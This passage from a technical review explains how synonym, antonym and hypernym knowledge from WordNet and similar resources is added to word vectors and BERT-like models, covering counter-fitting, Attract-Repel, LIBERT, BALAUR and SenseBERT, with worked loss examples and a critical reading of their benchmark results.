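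The total weights the antonym, synonym and preservation terms equally. For example, if *cheap* is at (0.8, 0.6) and *expensive* is at (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04 and the antonym term is 0.96. Suppose *inexpensive*, a synonym of *cheap*, is fixed at (1, 0), and *price*, an unlisted neighbour of both *cheap* and *expensive*, is fixed at (0.71, 0.71). The synonym term is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the preservation term is zero because nothing has moved.

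The antonym term decreases fastest if *cheap* moves in the direction (0.168, −0.224), which increases its first number and reduces its second. The pull from *inexpensive* acts in the same direction. *Expensive* moves the opposite way, along (−0.224, 0.168). The two words swing apart, and both leave *price* behind:

| | Start | Partly apart | At a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cheap* | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) | (1, 0) |
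| *expensive* | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Antonym repel | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Synonym attract | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Preservation | 0 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Total loss | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.13 |

The partly separated position has the lowest total of the three, so the words stop short of a right angle. In a real vocabulary the neighbours can move too. *Costly* can follow *expensive*, which removes the penalty for that pair. (*Cheap* and *expensive* are also old neighbours of each other. Taken literally, the preservation term would count that pair as well, twice, and at least cancel the push. The table leaves it out.)

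The 12,802 antonym pairs came from WordNet and the Paraphrase Database, a collection that treats English words as equivalent when they share a foreign translation. The 31,828 synonym pairs came from the Paraphrase Database alone. A counter-fitting run took under two minutes on a laptop. Before counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of *expensive* in the GloVe vectors included *cheaper* and *inexpensive*. Afterwards they were *costly*, *pricy*, *overpriced*, *pricey* and *afford*.

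The unmodified GloVe vectors scored 0.41 on SimLex-999. Adding only the paraphrase synonyms raised the score to 0.46, adding only WordNet's antonyms raised it to 0.52, and adding both raised it to 0.58. This is unusually direct evidence that antonym knowledge caused a gain, because the antonyms raised the score more than twice as much as the synonyms did, with everything else unchanged.

The evidence that counter-fitting teaches opposition in general is weaker. Mrkšić and colleagues published 17 of the worst errors from another set of vectors, and counter-fitting repaired eight of them. Three of the repaired pairs are opposites (*sunset* and *sunrise*, *south* and *north*, *go* and *come*), all of which were in the constraint lists. *Groom* and *bride* stayed wrong, as did *dinner* and *breakfast*. The other five repaired pairs, such as *violent* and *angry*, were not in the lists and were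 mostly similar words that the original vectors had placed too far apart.

The dialogue gains were smaller. The task is to track what a user has asked for, such as a cheap restaurant in the north, using a dictionary of rephrasings built from the vectors. Accuracy rose from 72.5% with plain GloVe vectors to 73.4% with counter-fitted ones for restaurants, and from 60.9% to 62.8% for tourist information. These runs also treated all competing values as antonyms, including *Chinese* and *Indian* food, so WordNet's antonyms were only part of the reason for the gains.

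### Attract-Repel

Counter-fitting pushes two antonyms apart without looking at where other words are. A successor by an overlapping group, Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, makes each move depend on other words. The algorithm, Attract-Repel, processes 50 synonym pairs and 50 antonym pairs at a time. For each word in an antonym pair it finds the furthest other word in the batch, *t*, and the loss for the pair is

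max(0, *x*ₗ · *x*ᵣ − *x*ₗ · *t*ₗ) + max(0, *x*ₗ · *x*ᵣ − *x*ᵣ · *t*ᵣ).

The vectors have length 1, so these products are cosine similarities. If the furthest words have a similarity of 0.10 to *cheap* and to *expensive*, the loss is 0.86 + 0.86 = 1.72. It falls to zero once the antonyms are as far from each other as from those words. Each synonym must instead be closer to its partner than to the nearest other word, by a margin of 0.6. Another term keeps each vector near its original position.

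On a rescored SimLex-999 and its German translation, Attract-Repel beat counter-fitting clearly:

| Vectors | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Counter-fitting, synonyms and antonyms | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Attract-Repel, synonyms only | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Attract-Repel, antonyms only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Attract-Repel, both | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The English run used about 640,000 synonym pairs and 5,000 antonym pairs, but the antonym pairs accounted for a noticeable part of the gain. Adding links to words in other languages raised the scores to 0.71 for English and 0.62 for German.

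Mrkšić and colleagues ran the same procedure on random vectors, which had learned nothing from text, and the English SimLex-999 score still rose from 0.01 to 0.54. A high score may therefore largely reflect what is in the resource. The researchers also discounted the score of 0.74 that counter-fitting had reached from stronger starting vectors, because the developers of those vectors had tuned their settings on SimLex-999.

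In dialogue tracking, the share of turns in which the system got every request right rose from 77.6% to 80.9% in English and from 46.6% to 52.4% in German. However, a competing set of English vectors reached 81.6% despite scoring only 0.32 on SimLex-999, so a higher similarity score did not guarantee better tracking.

Pushing antonyms away can make them hard to distinguish from unrelated words, which are also far away. *Expensive* may end up as far from *cheap* as *banana* is. In *Revisit Word Embeddings With Semantic Lexicons for Modeling Lexical Contrast* (2017), Liu, Liu and Chen tried to fix this by placing synonyms nearest, unrelated words in the middle and antonyms furthest out. On a test of choosing a word's opposite from five candidates, the F1 score for one set of word2vec vectors rose from 0.13 to 0.63. The method used 520,734 antonym pairs, which may have included some of the test's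 answers.

### Words outside the resource

Retrofitting and Attract-Repel change only words that appear in a constraint. The loss contains nothing that would move any other word, so it keeps its old vector. (Counter-fitting can drag a few neighbours along through its preservation term.) Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Specialisation*, found that a typical set of constraints covered only 16.6% of the vocabulary of one collection of vectors. They extended the change to the rest in three steps:

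1. Run Attract-Repel on the words that the constraints cover. Each now has an old vector and a new one.
2. Train a neural network with five hidden layers to predict the new vector from the old.
3. Apply the network to all the words that the constraints leave out.

To test this, they deleted every constraint that contained a test word. Attract-Repel alone then left the GloVe score at 0.408, and the network raised it to 0.603. With all constraints, Attract-Repel reached 0.690 and the network added only 0.015, since the constraints already covered 93.7% of the SimLex-999 words. In German, which had fewer constraints, the score rose from 0.267 to 0.367 when the resource contained no test words.

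This is much better evidence of generalisation than the earlier scores, but it may not apply to antonyms. The network transforms one vector at a time and has no information about which words are opposites. If *cheap* and *expensive* have almost the same old vector, it will tend to give them almost the same new one. It could still raise the score by learning to separate similar words from associated ones, and Vulić and colleagues didn't report antonym pairs separately. A follow-up, *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018), changed how the network learns and extended the transformation to languages with no lexical resources.

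### GermaNet and small German corpora

The technique suits projects with little text because the vectors need no retraining. Hagen (2022), in *Verwendung von Wissensgraphen zur inhaltlichen Ergänzung kleinerer Textkorpora*, trained German vectors on 20 MB of web text, about 3.6 million words, and added GermaNet in two ways. One was retrofitting, and the other computed a separate vector for each GermaNet word from its links, joined it to the text vector and compressed the result. About 62% of the vocabulary was missing from GermaNet, and those words received random numbers in place of a GermaNet vector.

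The German SimLex-999 score rose from 0.224 to 0.267 with retrofitting and to 0.278 with both methods combined. Retrofitting on synonyms alone gave 0.253. Plain vectors needed about three times as much text to match the combined result. Vectors from 120 MB of text plus GermaNet did as well as a word2vec model trained on the German Wikipedia, but below about 10 MB, GermaNet no longer helped. This benefits historians and dialect researchers, but the advantage came from making up for missing text. Hagen didn't test antonyms separately, and plain retrofitting would pull linked antonyms together like any other linked pair.

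In *SenseFitting*, Stoeckel, Ahmed and Mehler (2019) pushed German antonyms apart by applying Attract-Repel to vectors for individual word senses. Separate vectors keep two senses of *Stück*, a piece of music and a stage play, from being merged. The GermaNet constraints raised the correlation with their own annotations of 210 sense pairs by about 0.31. However, GermaNet supplied 685,484 synonym relations and only 3,426 antonym relations. The volunteer-written German Wiktionary supplied 51,173 antonym relations, about fifteen times as many, but a program first had to work out which sense many of its links referred to.

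### Why this doesn't work on transformers

All of these methods need a table with one vector per word, because they measure and change the distance between pairs of entries. Lauscher, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *Specializing Unsupervised Pretraining Models for Word-Level Semantic Similarity*, gave this as a reason the methods don't apply directly to models like BERT. The hidden state for *cheap* changes with the sentence, so there is no single vector to move away from *expensive*.

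A program could edit BERT's table of input vectors, but the table has one vector per token, and BERT splits rarer words such as *regenerated* into several tokens. Moving those tokens' vectors would also change the input for every other word that contains them. The later layers have also learned to work with the original input vectors, and they may not preserve a distance set at the input.

Some systems, such as GiBERT, feed the edited vectors to BERT as extra input. Others, such as BALAUR, use only the word pairs and train the transformer itself on them.

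## Learning word relations as an extra pretraining task

A transformer has no fixed word vectors to edit, but it adapts to whatever it has to predict during training. Two research groups therefore gave BERT-like models an auxiliary task about word relations alongside the usual prediction of hidden words. Each group trained one model from scratch with this task and another in the same way without it. This is a better design than comparing a new model with a published one, because the two models differ only in the word relations and the extra training that comes with them.

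### LIBERT: from a word pair to a training example

Lauscher and colleagues called their model LIBERT, for "Lexically Informed BERT". They worried mainly that models trained on text confuse similar words with merely related ones, such as *cup* and *coffee*. They trained the model to decide whether two words, shown without a surrounding sentence, are similar in meaning.

Of the similar pairs, 1,023,082 are synonyms from WordNet and Roget's Thesaurus. The other 326,187 link a word to its direct hypernym in WordNet. All 1.35 million pairs get the same label, so *car* counts as similar to both *automobile* and *vehicle*. The list contains no antonym pairs.

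The pair (*mended*, *regenerated*) becomes a training example in four steps:

1. A program splits the words into tokens from BERT's vocabulary. *Mended* becomes *men* and *ded*, and *regenerated* becomes *reg*, *ener* and *ated*.
2. It arranges the tokens like a pair of sentences, with a marker at the front and a separator after each word. That makes eight positions. Each position's input is the sum of a vector for the token, one for the position and one that tells the first word from the second.
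3. The transformer processes the sequence, and its output at the front marker, a vector *x* of 768 numbers, summarizes the pair.
4. As in fine-tuning, a small classifier turns *x* into probabilities for the labels, here "similar" and "not similar". The loss is −ln *p*(correct label). If the model gives "similar" a probability of 0.8, the loss for this pair is 0.22, and at 0.2 it is 1.61.

A model trained only on similar pairs would learn to answer "similar" every time, so it also needs counterexamples. The program makes two for each true pair, using other words in the same batch (the small group of examples that the model processes together). In one counterexample, it replaces *mended* with the batch word closest to *regenerated*. In the other, it replaces *regenerated* with the batch word closest to *mended*. It measures closeness by cosine similarity between static word vectors.

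These counterexamples are deliberately hard. If the batch also contains *purple* and *cloth*, the program will probably pair *mended* with *cloth*, since people mend cloth and the two words appear in the same texts. The model could easily reject *purple*, but to reject *cloth* it has to distinguish similarity from association.

Antonyms are close together in static vector space, so they make good negative examples too. If (*cheap*, *inexpensive*) and (*costly*, *expensive*) were in the same batch, the program might well pair *cheap* with *expensive* and label them "not similar". But each batch held only 16 examples, so two such pairs would seldom appear together. Even when they did, *cheap* and *expensive* would get the same label as *mended* and *cloth*. LIBERT's extra task has no label for antonyms, so at best it teaches the model that they aren't synonyms.

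During pretraining, LIBERT alternates between one batch of ordinary text and one batch of word pairs. After a million text steps, it has also taken a million steps on word pairs, enough at 16 examples per batch to go through all the pairs and their counterexamples about four times. The comparison model took only the text steps, so LIBERT had twice as many updates. Lauscher and colleagues did not train a control model, for example on pairs with shuffled labels, so some of LIBERT's advantage could come from additional practice with rare words rather than from the labels.

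### What LIBERT changed on GLUE

Both models used BERT's smaller, 12-layer architecture and were trained on English Wikipedia. Because of limited hardware, the batches were a sixteenth the size BERT's developers used, so each step covered a sixteenth as much text. The scores below are from the GLUE test sets after 1 and 2 million training steps on text.

| | BERT, 1M | LIBERT, 1M | BERT, 2M | LIBERT, 2M |
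|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 21.5 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| Film-review sentiment | 87.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| Sentence paraphrases (accuracy) | 78.8 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Question paraphrases (accuracy) | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Question answering as inference | 85.8 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
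| Smaller inference set (RTE) | 61.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Diagnostic set | 26.8 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |

After 2 million steps, LIBERT leads on nine of the ten rows and ties on the other. By far its largest gain at both points is on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which has no obvious connection with synonyms and none with antonyms. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that LIBERT helps most where there is little data for fine-tuning. The grammar task fits this explanation, with 8,551 training examples compared with 392,702 for MNLI. RTE doesn't, because it has only 2,490 examples and LIBERT's lead there is 0.2 points after 2 million steps.

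On MNLI, the GLUE task where antonyms should matter most, the word pairs made no real difference after 1 million steps. After 2 million, LIBERT got about 118 more of the 9,796 matched sentence pairs right and about 69 more of the 9,847 mismatched ones. Better handling of synonyms and antonyms could explain these gains, but so could ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers published one score per model and no measure of how much scores vary when training is repeated.

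### Gains on word meaning and negated words

The diagnostic set gives a better idea of what improved, because it has a separate score (*R*₃ times 100) for each linguistic phenomenon.

| | BERT, 1M | LIBERT, 1M | BERT, 2M | LIBERT, 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical semantics, all** | 24.5 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| Lexical entailment | 17.5 | 28.5 | 21.2 | 33.2 |
| Morphological negation | 29.3 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
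| Factivity | 4.9 | 18.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Redundancy | 22.5 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Named entities | 15.6 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| Quantifiers | 57.2 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 68.4 |
| **Sentence structure** | 38.8 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| **Logic** | 19.6 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| **Knowledge and common sense** | 12.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 18.3 |

After 2 million steps, LIBERT scores 9.3 points higher on lexical semantics than the model trained without the word pairs, the same on sentence structure, and slightly lower on common sense. If LIBERT were simply a better-trained model, the gains should be spread more evenly, so this is the study's best evidence that the word relations themselves had an effect. Lexical entailment covers cases like *dog* and *animal*, and LIBERT had trained on a third of a million pairs of that kind.

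(The running text of the paper gives a relative gain of 29.1% on logic for both checkpoints. The table supports that figure only for the first. At 2 million steps, the rise from 21.7 to 24.5 is a gain of about 13%.)

On morphological negation (*affordable* and *unaffordable*), the score rose from 51.3 to 72.0, although LIBERT was never trained on pairs labelled as opposites. It may have learned the distinction from synonyms. A thesaurus may link *unaffordable* to *expensive*. To recognise that pair, a model has to use the prefix, because it can't rely on the part of the word that *unaffordable* shares with *affordable*.

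Lauscher and colleagues attribute BERT's weakness here to learning from context. They argue that rare words can't be the cause, because BERT splits them into familiar pieces. But the plain BERT model improved from 29.3 to 51.3 after another million steps of training on text, a gain as large as the one from adding word pairs at 1 million steps. BERT evidently learns negating prefixes from more text as well. These categories are also small parts of an 1,100-example set. Redundancy has the same score in three of the four columns, which suggests that a few answers can determine its score.

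### Choosing a simpler word

Lexical simplification is a more direct test of whether a model prefers synonyms. The task is to replace a difficult word with an easier one that means the same. In "Einstein unlocked the door to the atomic age", a good system might replace *unlocked* with *opened*. It should avoid *repaired*, which is related but not a synonym, and *closed*, which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning.

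The researchers used an existing procedure in which a program gives the model the sentence twice, the second time with *unlocked* hidden, and takes the six words the model rates most likely. The program ranks them by the average of four criteria: the model's probability for the word, how plausible the model rates the sentence containing it, the word's similarity to *unlocked* in static vectors, and how common the word is. An answer is correct if people had suggested the same word.

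| Dataset | Sentences | BERT, 2M | LIBERT, 2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexMTurk | 500 | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| BenchLS | 929 | 42.4% | 48.9% |
| NNSeval | 239 | 25.9% | 28.0% |

These gains are larger than the ones on MNLI, and the gains in proposing candidates grew between 1 and 2 million training steps. The three datasets aren't independent, though, because two of them draw on the third, LexMTurk. LIBERT had also seen over a million synonym pairs, and Lauscher and colleagues did not report removing the test words from them, so LIBERT may have recalled some of the answers. They also did not sort the errors by type, so it's unclear whether LIBERT proposed fewer opposites like *closed* or only fewer related words like *repaired*.

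### BALAUR: one head per relation

LIBERT treats synonyms and hypernyms as the same relation and needs extra examples that contain no sentences. Mircea and Cheung designed BALAUR to avoid both problems. It has a separate head, a small neural network, for each of four relations (hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms and antonyms). The heads work on hidden states that the model already computes for ordinary text.

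BALAUR has a concept vector for each of 15,612 synsets, so it doesn't have to compare the hidden states of related words, such as *dog* and *canine*, with each other. That comparison would be difficult because related words rarely occur in the same sentence, and comparing words across sentences gives far too many combinations. Each concept vector is a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, changes during training and is the same in every sentence. Since these vectors don't depend on the model's vocabulary, the model can also learn about concepts for which it has no single token.

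Suppose the training text contains "The dog jumped over the fence". The hypernym head does the following:

1. It takes the hidden state that the transformer has computed for *dog*.
2. It passes this state through a two-layer network, and passes every concept vector through another. The two networks share their second layer.
3. It multiplies the transformed hidden state by each transformed concept vector. The result is a score *S* for each concept, which is high when the two vectors are similar.
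4. For each concept that WordNet lists as a hypernym of *dog*, it computes the loss

−log( exp(*S*_correct) / Σ exp(*S*) ),

where the sum runs over all concepts. It then averages these losses over all the related pairs in the batch.

The program averages the losses of the four heads and adds the result to the loss for predicting hidden words. Training adjusts the transformer, the heads and the concept vectors together. Each head's loss is called contrastive because it raises the score of the right concept relative to all the others.

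If there are only three concepts, and *canine* scores 2, *animal* 1 and *poem* 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. *Canine* has a share of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, so its loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. *Animal* is also a correct hypernym, and its share of 0.24 gives a loss of 1.41. The average loss is 0.91. Training can reduce it by lowering the score of *poem* and raising that of *animal*, but it can't reach zero because the shares of the two correct concepts can't add up to more than 1. The lowest possible average is 0.69, when each has a share of one half.

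The antonym head works the same way, learning to give the concept *defeat* a high score for the word *victory*. Attract-Repel used a single space, but BALAUR places synonyms close together in one space and antonyms close together in another. BALAUR's training therefore encourages the model to keep the two relations apart, while LIBERT's does not.

The antonym head only requires that the opposite of *victory* be predictable from the word's hidden state, and models trained on text are already good at naming opposites. The loss doesn't train the model to recognize that "They celebrated the victory" and "They celebrated the defeat" can't describe the same event. A model would still have to learn that from inference examples.

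The antonym head also has very little to learn from. Mircea (2023), in *Language Model Pretraining with Lexical Semantic Relations*, the master's thesis that introduced BALAUR, counts the pairs of tokens and concepts for each head:

| Head | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hyponyms | 55,262 |
| Hypernyms | 49,283 |
| Synonyms | 46,902 |
| Antonyms | 1,491 |

Antonyms make up about 1% of the total. The program averages within each head first, so the other relations don't outweigh them, and a single antonym pair counts more than a single hypernym pair. But all the concepts are noun synsets, so most of WordNet's antonyms are missing.

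### Predicting words and hypernyms

Mircea and Cheung followed a recipe for pretraining BERT's larger, 24-layer architecture on a small budget. They trained for 25,000 steps of 4,096 sequences each on text from Wikipedia and books. After pretraining, they discarded the heads, so BALAUR and its comparison model differ only in their weights.

BALAUR was better at ordinary word prediction. On hidden words picked at random, the average loss fell from 1.659 to 1.587, so the typical probability of the right word rose from about 19.0% to 20.5%. On words that have relations in WordNet, the loss fell from 3.359 to 3.201, and the probability rose from about 3.5% to 4.1%. The relative improvement in the loss was almost the same (4.3% and 4.5%), so the benefit wasn't confined to the words the heads covered. The heads may have given the model a generally better start, since the advantage appeared early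 and lasted throughout training.

To test hypernyms directly, they built fill-in prompts from WordNet, such as "In the context of hypernymy, a volcano is a type of ___." The missing word is the more general term in 5,217 prompts and the more specific one in 4,115. Each prompt's score is 1 divided by the correct word's rank in the model's predictions, so a correct word in second place scores 0.5. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. The table gives results when predictions can be any word in the model's vocabulary.

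| | Published BERT | Comparison model | BALAUR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms: right word first | 1.78% | 0.88% | 1.60% | 5.29% |
| Hypernyms: mean reciprocal rank | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.114 |
| Hyponyms: right word first | 2.76% | 2.03% | 1.85% | 3.37% |
| Hyponyms: mean reciprocal rank | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.081 |

These scores are very low, even though the prompts come from the same WordNet relations that BALAUR trained on. Some of the failures are artificial, because only direct hypernyms count as correct. The models also tend to repeat the word in the prompt, as in "a daisy is a type of daisy". The comparison model's first guess did this in 87.81% of hypernym prompts. BALAUR reduced this to 69.59%, but the rate for the published BERT model, which was not trained on WordNet relations, was only 50.17%.

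Individual answers show a clear shift from related words toward more general ones in BALAUR. Asked what a church is a type of, the comparison model gave *church* 74.78%, *religion* 2.83% and *structure* 1.25%, while BALAUR gave *church* 27.33%, *building* 21.45% and *structure* 15.57%.

RoBERTa, a later and better-trained version of BERT, found hypernyms more reliably than BALAUR, even though it had no WordNet training. It was trained on 161 GB of text, compared with BALAUR's 16 GB. The models differ in other ways too, but for hypernyms, ten times the text seems to have helped more than WordNet training did.

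### Inference, with and without negation

Mircea and Cheung then fine-tuned both models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI, a set of inference pairs whose answers depend on hypernyms. In one half of the set, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". In the other half, negation reverses the direction, so "not in a car" implies "not in a taxi". The figures are accuracies averaged over five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

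| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Comparison model | BALAUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 85.44% | 86.49% |
| SNLI | MoNLI without negation | 65.51% | 76.92% |
| SNLI | MoNLI with negation | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| SNLI and MoNLI | SNLI | 85.43% | 86.38% |
| SNLI and MoNLI | MoNLI with negation | 48.90% | 56.50% |

The largest gain here, 11.4 points, is on sentences without negation, where hypernym training should help. SNLI rose by about a point. This surprised the researchers, who took it to mean that some SNLI examples also depend on what the model learned from the heads. They didn't break the SNLI result down by label or type of word, so the effect on contradictions specifically is unknown.

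On negated sentences, accuracy was 0.50% without BALAUR and 0.10% with it, both far below random guessing. A model scores this badly when it applies a learned rule backwards, in this case by ignoring the word *not*. Mircea and Cheung say that BALAUR made the result worse and suggest that its heads ignore negation, but the drop is too small to mean much. Information about word relations, such as that a taxi is a car, didn't help either model decide what follows from a negated sentence.

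Antonyms pose the same problem. "The shop is open" contradicts "The shop is closed", but "The shop is not open" agrees with it. A model that has only learned to predict a contradiction whenever *open* and *closed* appear together will get the second pair wrong. Adding more antonym pairs during pretraining would not fix this, because the pairs contain no negation.

When the fine-tuning data included MoNLI examples, BALAUR scored 7.6 points higher on negated sentences than the comparison model. The researchers were reluctant to interpret this gain because results on this set varied much more between seeds than the others did. A second experiment, which measured how quickly the models learn, showed a clearer advantage for BALAUR. The researchers divided MoNLI into five parts so that no hypernym or hyponym occurred in both the training and the validation data, and fine-tuned on four parts at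 a time. BALAUR's average accuracy was 93.01% on negated sentences, compared with 80.31% for the comparison model, and 86.78% on sentences without negation, compared with 82.14%.

They also split the results by whether BALAUR's heads had covered the words in an example. For sentences without negation, accuracy rose from 80.69% to 86.19% when the heads had covered both words. When they had covered neither, it rose from 58.33% to 72.22%, more than twice the gain. The model may have learned something general about hypernyms from the heads that carries over to new words. But BALAUR may also just be a slightly better language model overall, as its better prediction of random words suggests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the group of uncovered words may be small.

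### The antonym results are missing

BALAUR is one of the few methods that trains a transformer on antonyms as a relation of their own, but the paper reports no results on antonyms. It evaluates only hypernyms and hyponyms, as does Mircea's longer thesis. Neither includes a version of the model without the antonym head, or one with only that head, so we can't tell whether the 1,491 antonym pairs had any effect. The same applies to the synonym head.

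BALAUR's stated aim was to improve hypernym knowledge, so the lack of an antonym test isn't an oversight, but it does mean that BALAUR isn't evidence that WordNet repairs antonym errors. The prompts could have asked for "the opposite of victory" as easily as for "a type of volcano", with some antonym pairs kept out of training.

### Small budgets and single runs

Both studies used far less computing power than a commercial laboratory would. LIBERT's 2 million steps covered about 32 million text sequences of up to 128 tokens, and BALAUR's 25,000 steps covered about 102 million. Injected knowledge should help most when a model has trained on little text, because it hasn't yet learned from text what the database contains. If so, both studies probably overstate how much the same methods would help a model trained on more text.

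Lauscher and colleagues tested whether the gains vanish with longer training and concluded that they don't. Their GLUE scores are more mixed. Between 1 and 2 million steps, LIBERT's lead grew on MNLI but shrank from 9.9 points to 6.5 on grammaticality and from 6.0 to 2.5 on the diagnostic set. Its lead on lexical semantics fell only slightly, from 10.7 to 9.3. This is encouraging, but doubling a small amount of text is weak evidence of what happens with a thousand times as much.

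Random variation is also a problem, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ by a point on a benchmark. Mircea and Cheung repeated the fine-tuning five times, which accounts for some of this variation, but they don't report repeating the pretraining. Lauscher and colleagues don't report repeating either stage. Single runs are better evidence for LIBERT's 20-point gain on morphological negation than for its 1.2-point gain on MNLI, though the small number of negation examples weakens the evidence for the larger gain too.

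### Forgetting, and a later method for larger models

Attaching BALAUR's heads to an existing model and training it a little further would be much cheaper than pretraining from scratch. Mircea and Cheung tried this, but it consistently led to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. They give no figures and call it an open question how to add such knowledge to a finished model without loss elsewhere. They also couldn't afford to pretrain a GPT-type model to test whether the method works there too. For the largest models, a new pretraining run with extra heads would be a big expense for an uncertain gain.

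A more recent method, *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Zaki and colleagues, 2026), uses much larger models and freezes most of the network, which limits what new training can overwrite. In knowledge distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teachers were Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), two open models that predict the next word. Each student had 16 of its teacher's 32 layers, and training changed only the last two.

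The extra loss uses synonyms and antonyms from Wiktionary and Roget's Thesaurus. For each token, the program first runs the teacher over a large amount of text and groups the resulting hidden states into 5 or 10 clusters, whose centres stand for the token's different senses. During training, it then looks up the actual next word, its synonyms and its antonyms. The loss adds two terms:

*β*ₚ · mean of *D*(*n*, *p*) + *β*ₙ · mean of max(0, *γ* − *D*(*n*, *a*)).

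*n* is the student's hidden state, *p* is a sense vector for the next word or a synonym, *a* is one for an antonym, and *D* is the average squared difference between two vectors. The first term pulls the student toward the word and its synonyms, and the second pushes it away from antonyms until *D* is at least *γ*. For example, if *γ* is 1 and *D* for an antonym is 0.3, the second term adds 0.7 to the loss. It adds nothing once *D* reaches 1.

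Because antonyms are scarce, the method also uses a program to derive new pairs from old ones by removing negating prefixes and suffixes. Since *quit* and *discontinue* are synonyms, the program infers that *quit* and *continue* are antonyms. This produces many pairs, but the rule is crude. From *accurate* and *faultless*, for example, it derives *accurate* and *fault*, an adjective and a noun that aren't really opposites. The program also builds vectors for words of up to three tokens, which covers more than 90% of the relations. Single-token words, the only ones BALAUR can handle, would cover 60% of the antonym relations for Llama's vocabulary and 41% for Mistral's.

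Pushing the hidden state away from antonyms causes a problem that the BERT-based methods don't have. After "The soup was too", the student's hidden state has to make both *hot* and *cold* likely. When the text continues with *hot*, the extra loss pushes the state away from *cold*, and vice versa. This interferes with prediction. The loss should help more where the context already determines which word fits.

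The students trained with this loss beat students trained by plain distillation on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 61.26% to 64.38% for Llama and from 52.04% to 54.44% for Mistral, well outside the reported variation of about half a point. Some other gains were within that variation, such as Llama's rise from 76.43% to 76.70% on common-sense questions.

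The results don't show how much of the gains comes from antonyms, because Wang and colleagues always gave the two terms the same weight and so never tested the model without the antonym term. The pull toward the next word's own sense vectors gives the student additional information from the teacher, and this alone might explain the gains, without any thesaurus. None of the five benchmarks measures whether a model can tell synonyms from antonyms.

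## Changing what the model must predict for each word

LIBERT and BALAUR added a task about word relations to pretraining without changing the original task. Another approach keeps the ordinary sentences but changes what the model must predict for each word. For *lady* in "The lady is weeding her garden", the model might have to predict "a person" or one particular sense of *lady*.

Such labels, whether broad or narrow, don't record that *love* and *hate* exclude each other. With broad categories, the two words get the same label. With one label per sense, they get different labels, but so do unrelated words such as *love* and *Tuesday*.

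### SenseBERT and broad categories

*SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) uses the broadest labels. WordNet's lexicographers assign every word sense to one of 45 categories, called supersenses. There are 26 for nouns (such as food, animal, artifact and person), 15 for verbs, three for adjectives and one for adverbs. Like BERT, SenseBERT is trained on sentences with hidden words, but it predicts each hidden word's supersense as well as the word itself.

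As in BALAUR, the program accepts every sense of a word, so any of its supersenses counts as correct. *Sword* has only one, artifact. *Bass* has food, animal, artifact, person and others. If a word has *n* allowed supersenses, its extra loss is

−log Σ *p*(*s*) − (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*s*),

where both sums run over the allowed supersenses *s*. The first term reaches zero when all the probability is on allowed supersenses, however the model divides it. The second is lowest when the model divides it evenly, which stops the model from settling on one supersense too early.

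Suppose *bass* had only the four supersenses named above, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The first term is −log 0.85, or 0.16, and the second is 1.90. The second term can't fall below log 4, or 1.39, even when the sentence is clearly about food.

Levine and colleagues rely on varied text to remove this noise. In "This ___ is delicious", the hidden word might be *bass*, *chocolate* or *pickle*. *Bass* can also be an artifact and *pickle* a state, but food is the only category all three words share, so the model learns to predict food.

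The program also adds the vectors of a word's allowed supersenses to its input vector, which gives the model some information about rare words. It hides words with a single supersense more often, because their labels are unambiguous. The vocabulary has 60,000 tokens, twice the previous size, so fewer words split into fragments.

SenseBERT was tested on labelling words with their supersense and on Word in Context, the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (for example, a swimmer's *kick* and a cocktail's *kick*). In the "frozen" test, only a simple classifier on top of the model is trained.

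| | Supersenses, frozen | Supersenses, fine-tuned | Word in Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 65.1 | 79.2 | no result |
| BERT, 24 layers | 67.3 | 81.1 | 69.6 |
| SenseBERT, 12 layers | 75.6 | 83.0 | 70.3 |
| SenseBERT, 24 layers | 79.5 | 83.7 | 72.1 |

SenseBERT's large lead in the first column is unsurprising, since it was trained on those labels. Fine-tuning shrinks the lead to between 2.6 and 3.8 points. The 2.5-point gain on Word in Context is small, but it is better evidence that the model learned to tell senses apart.

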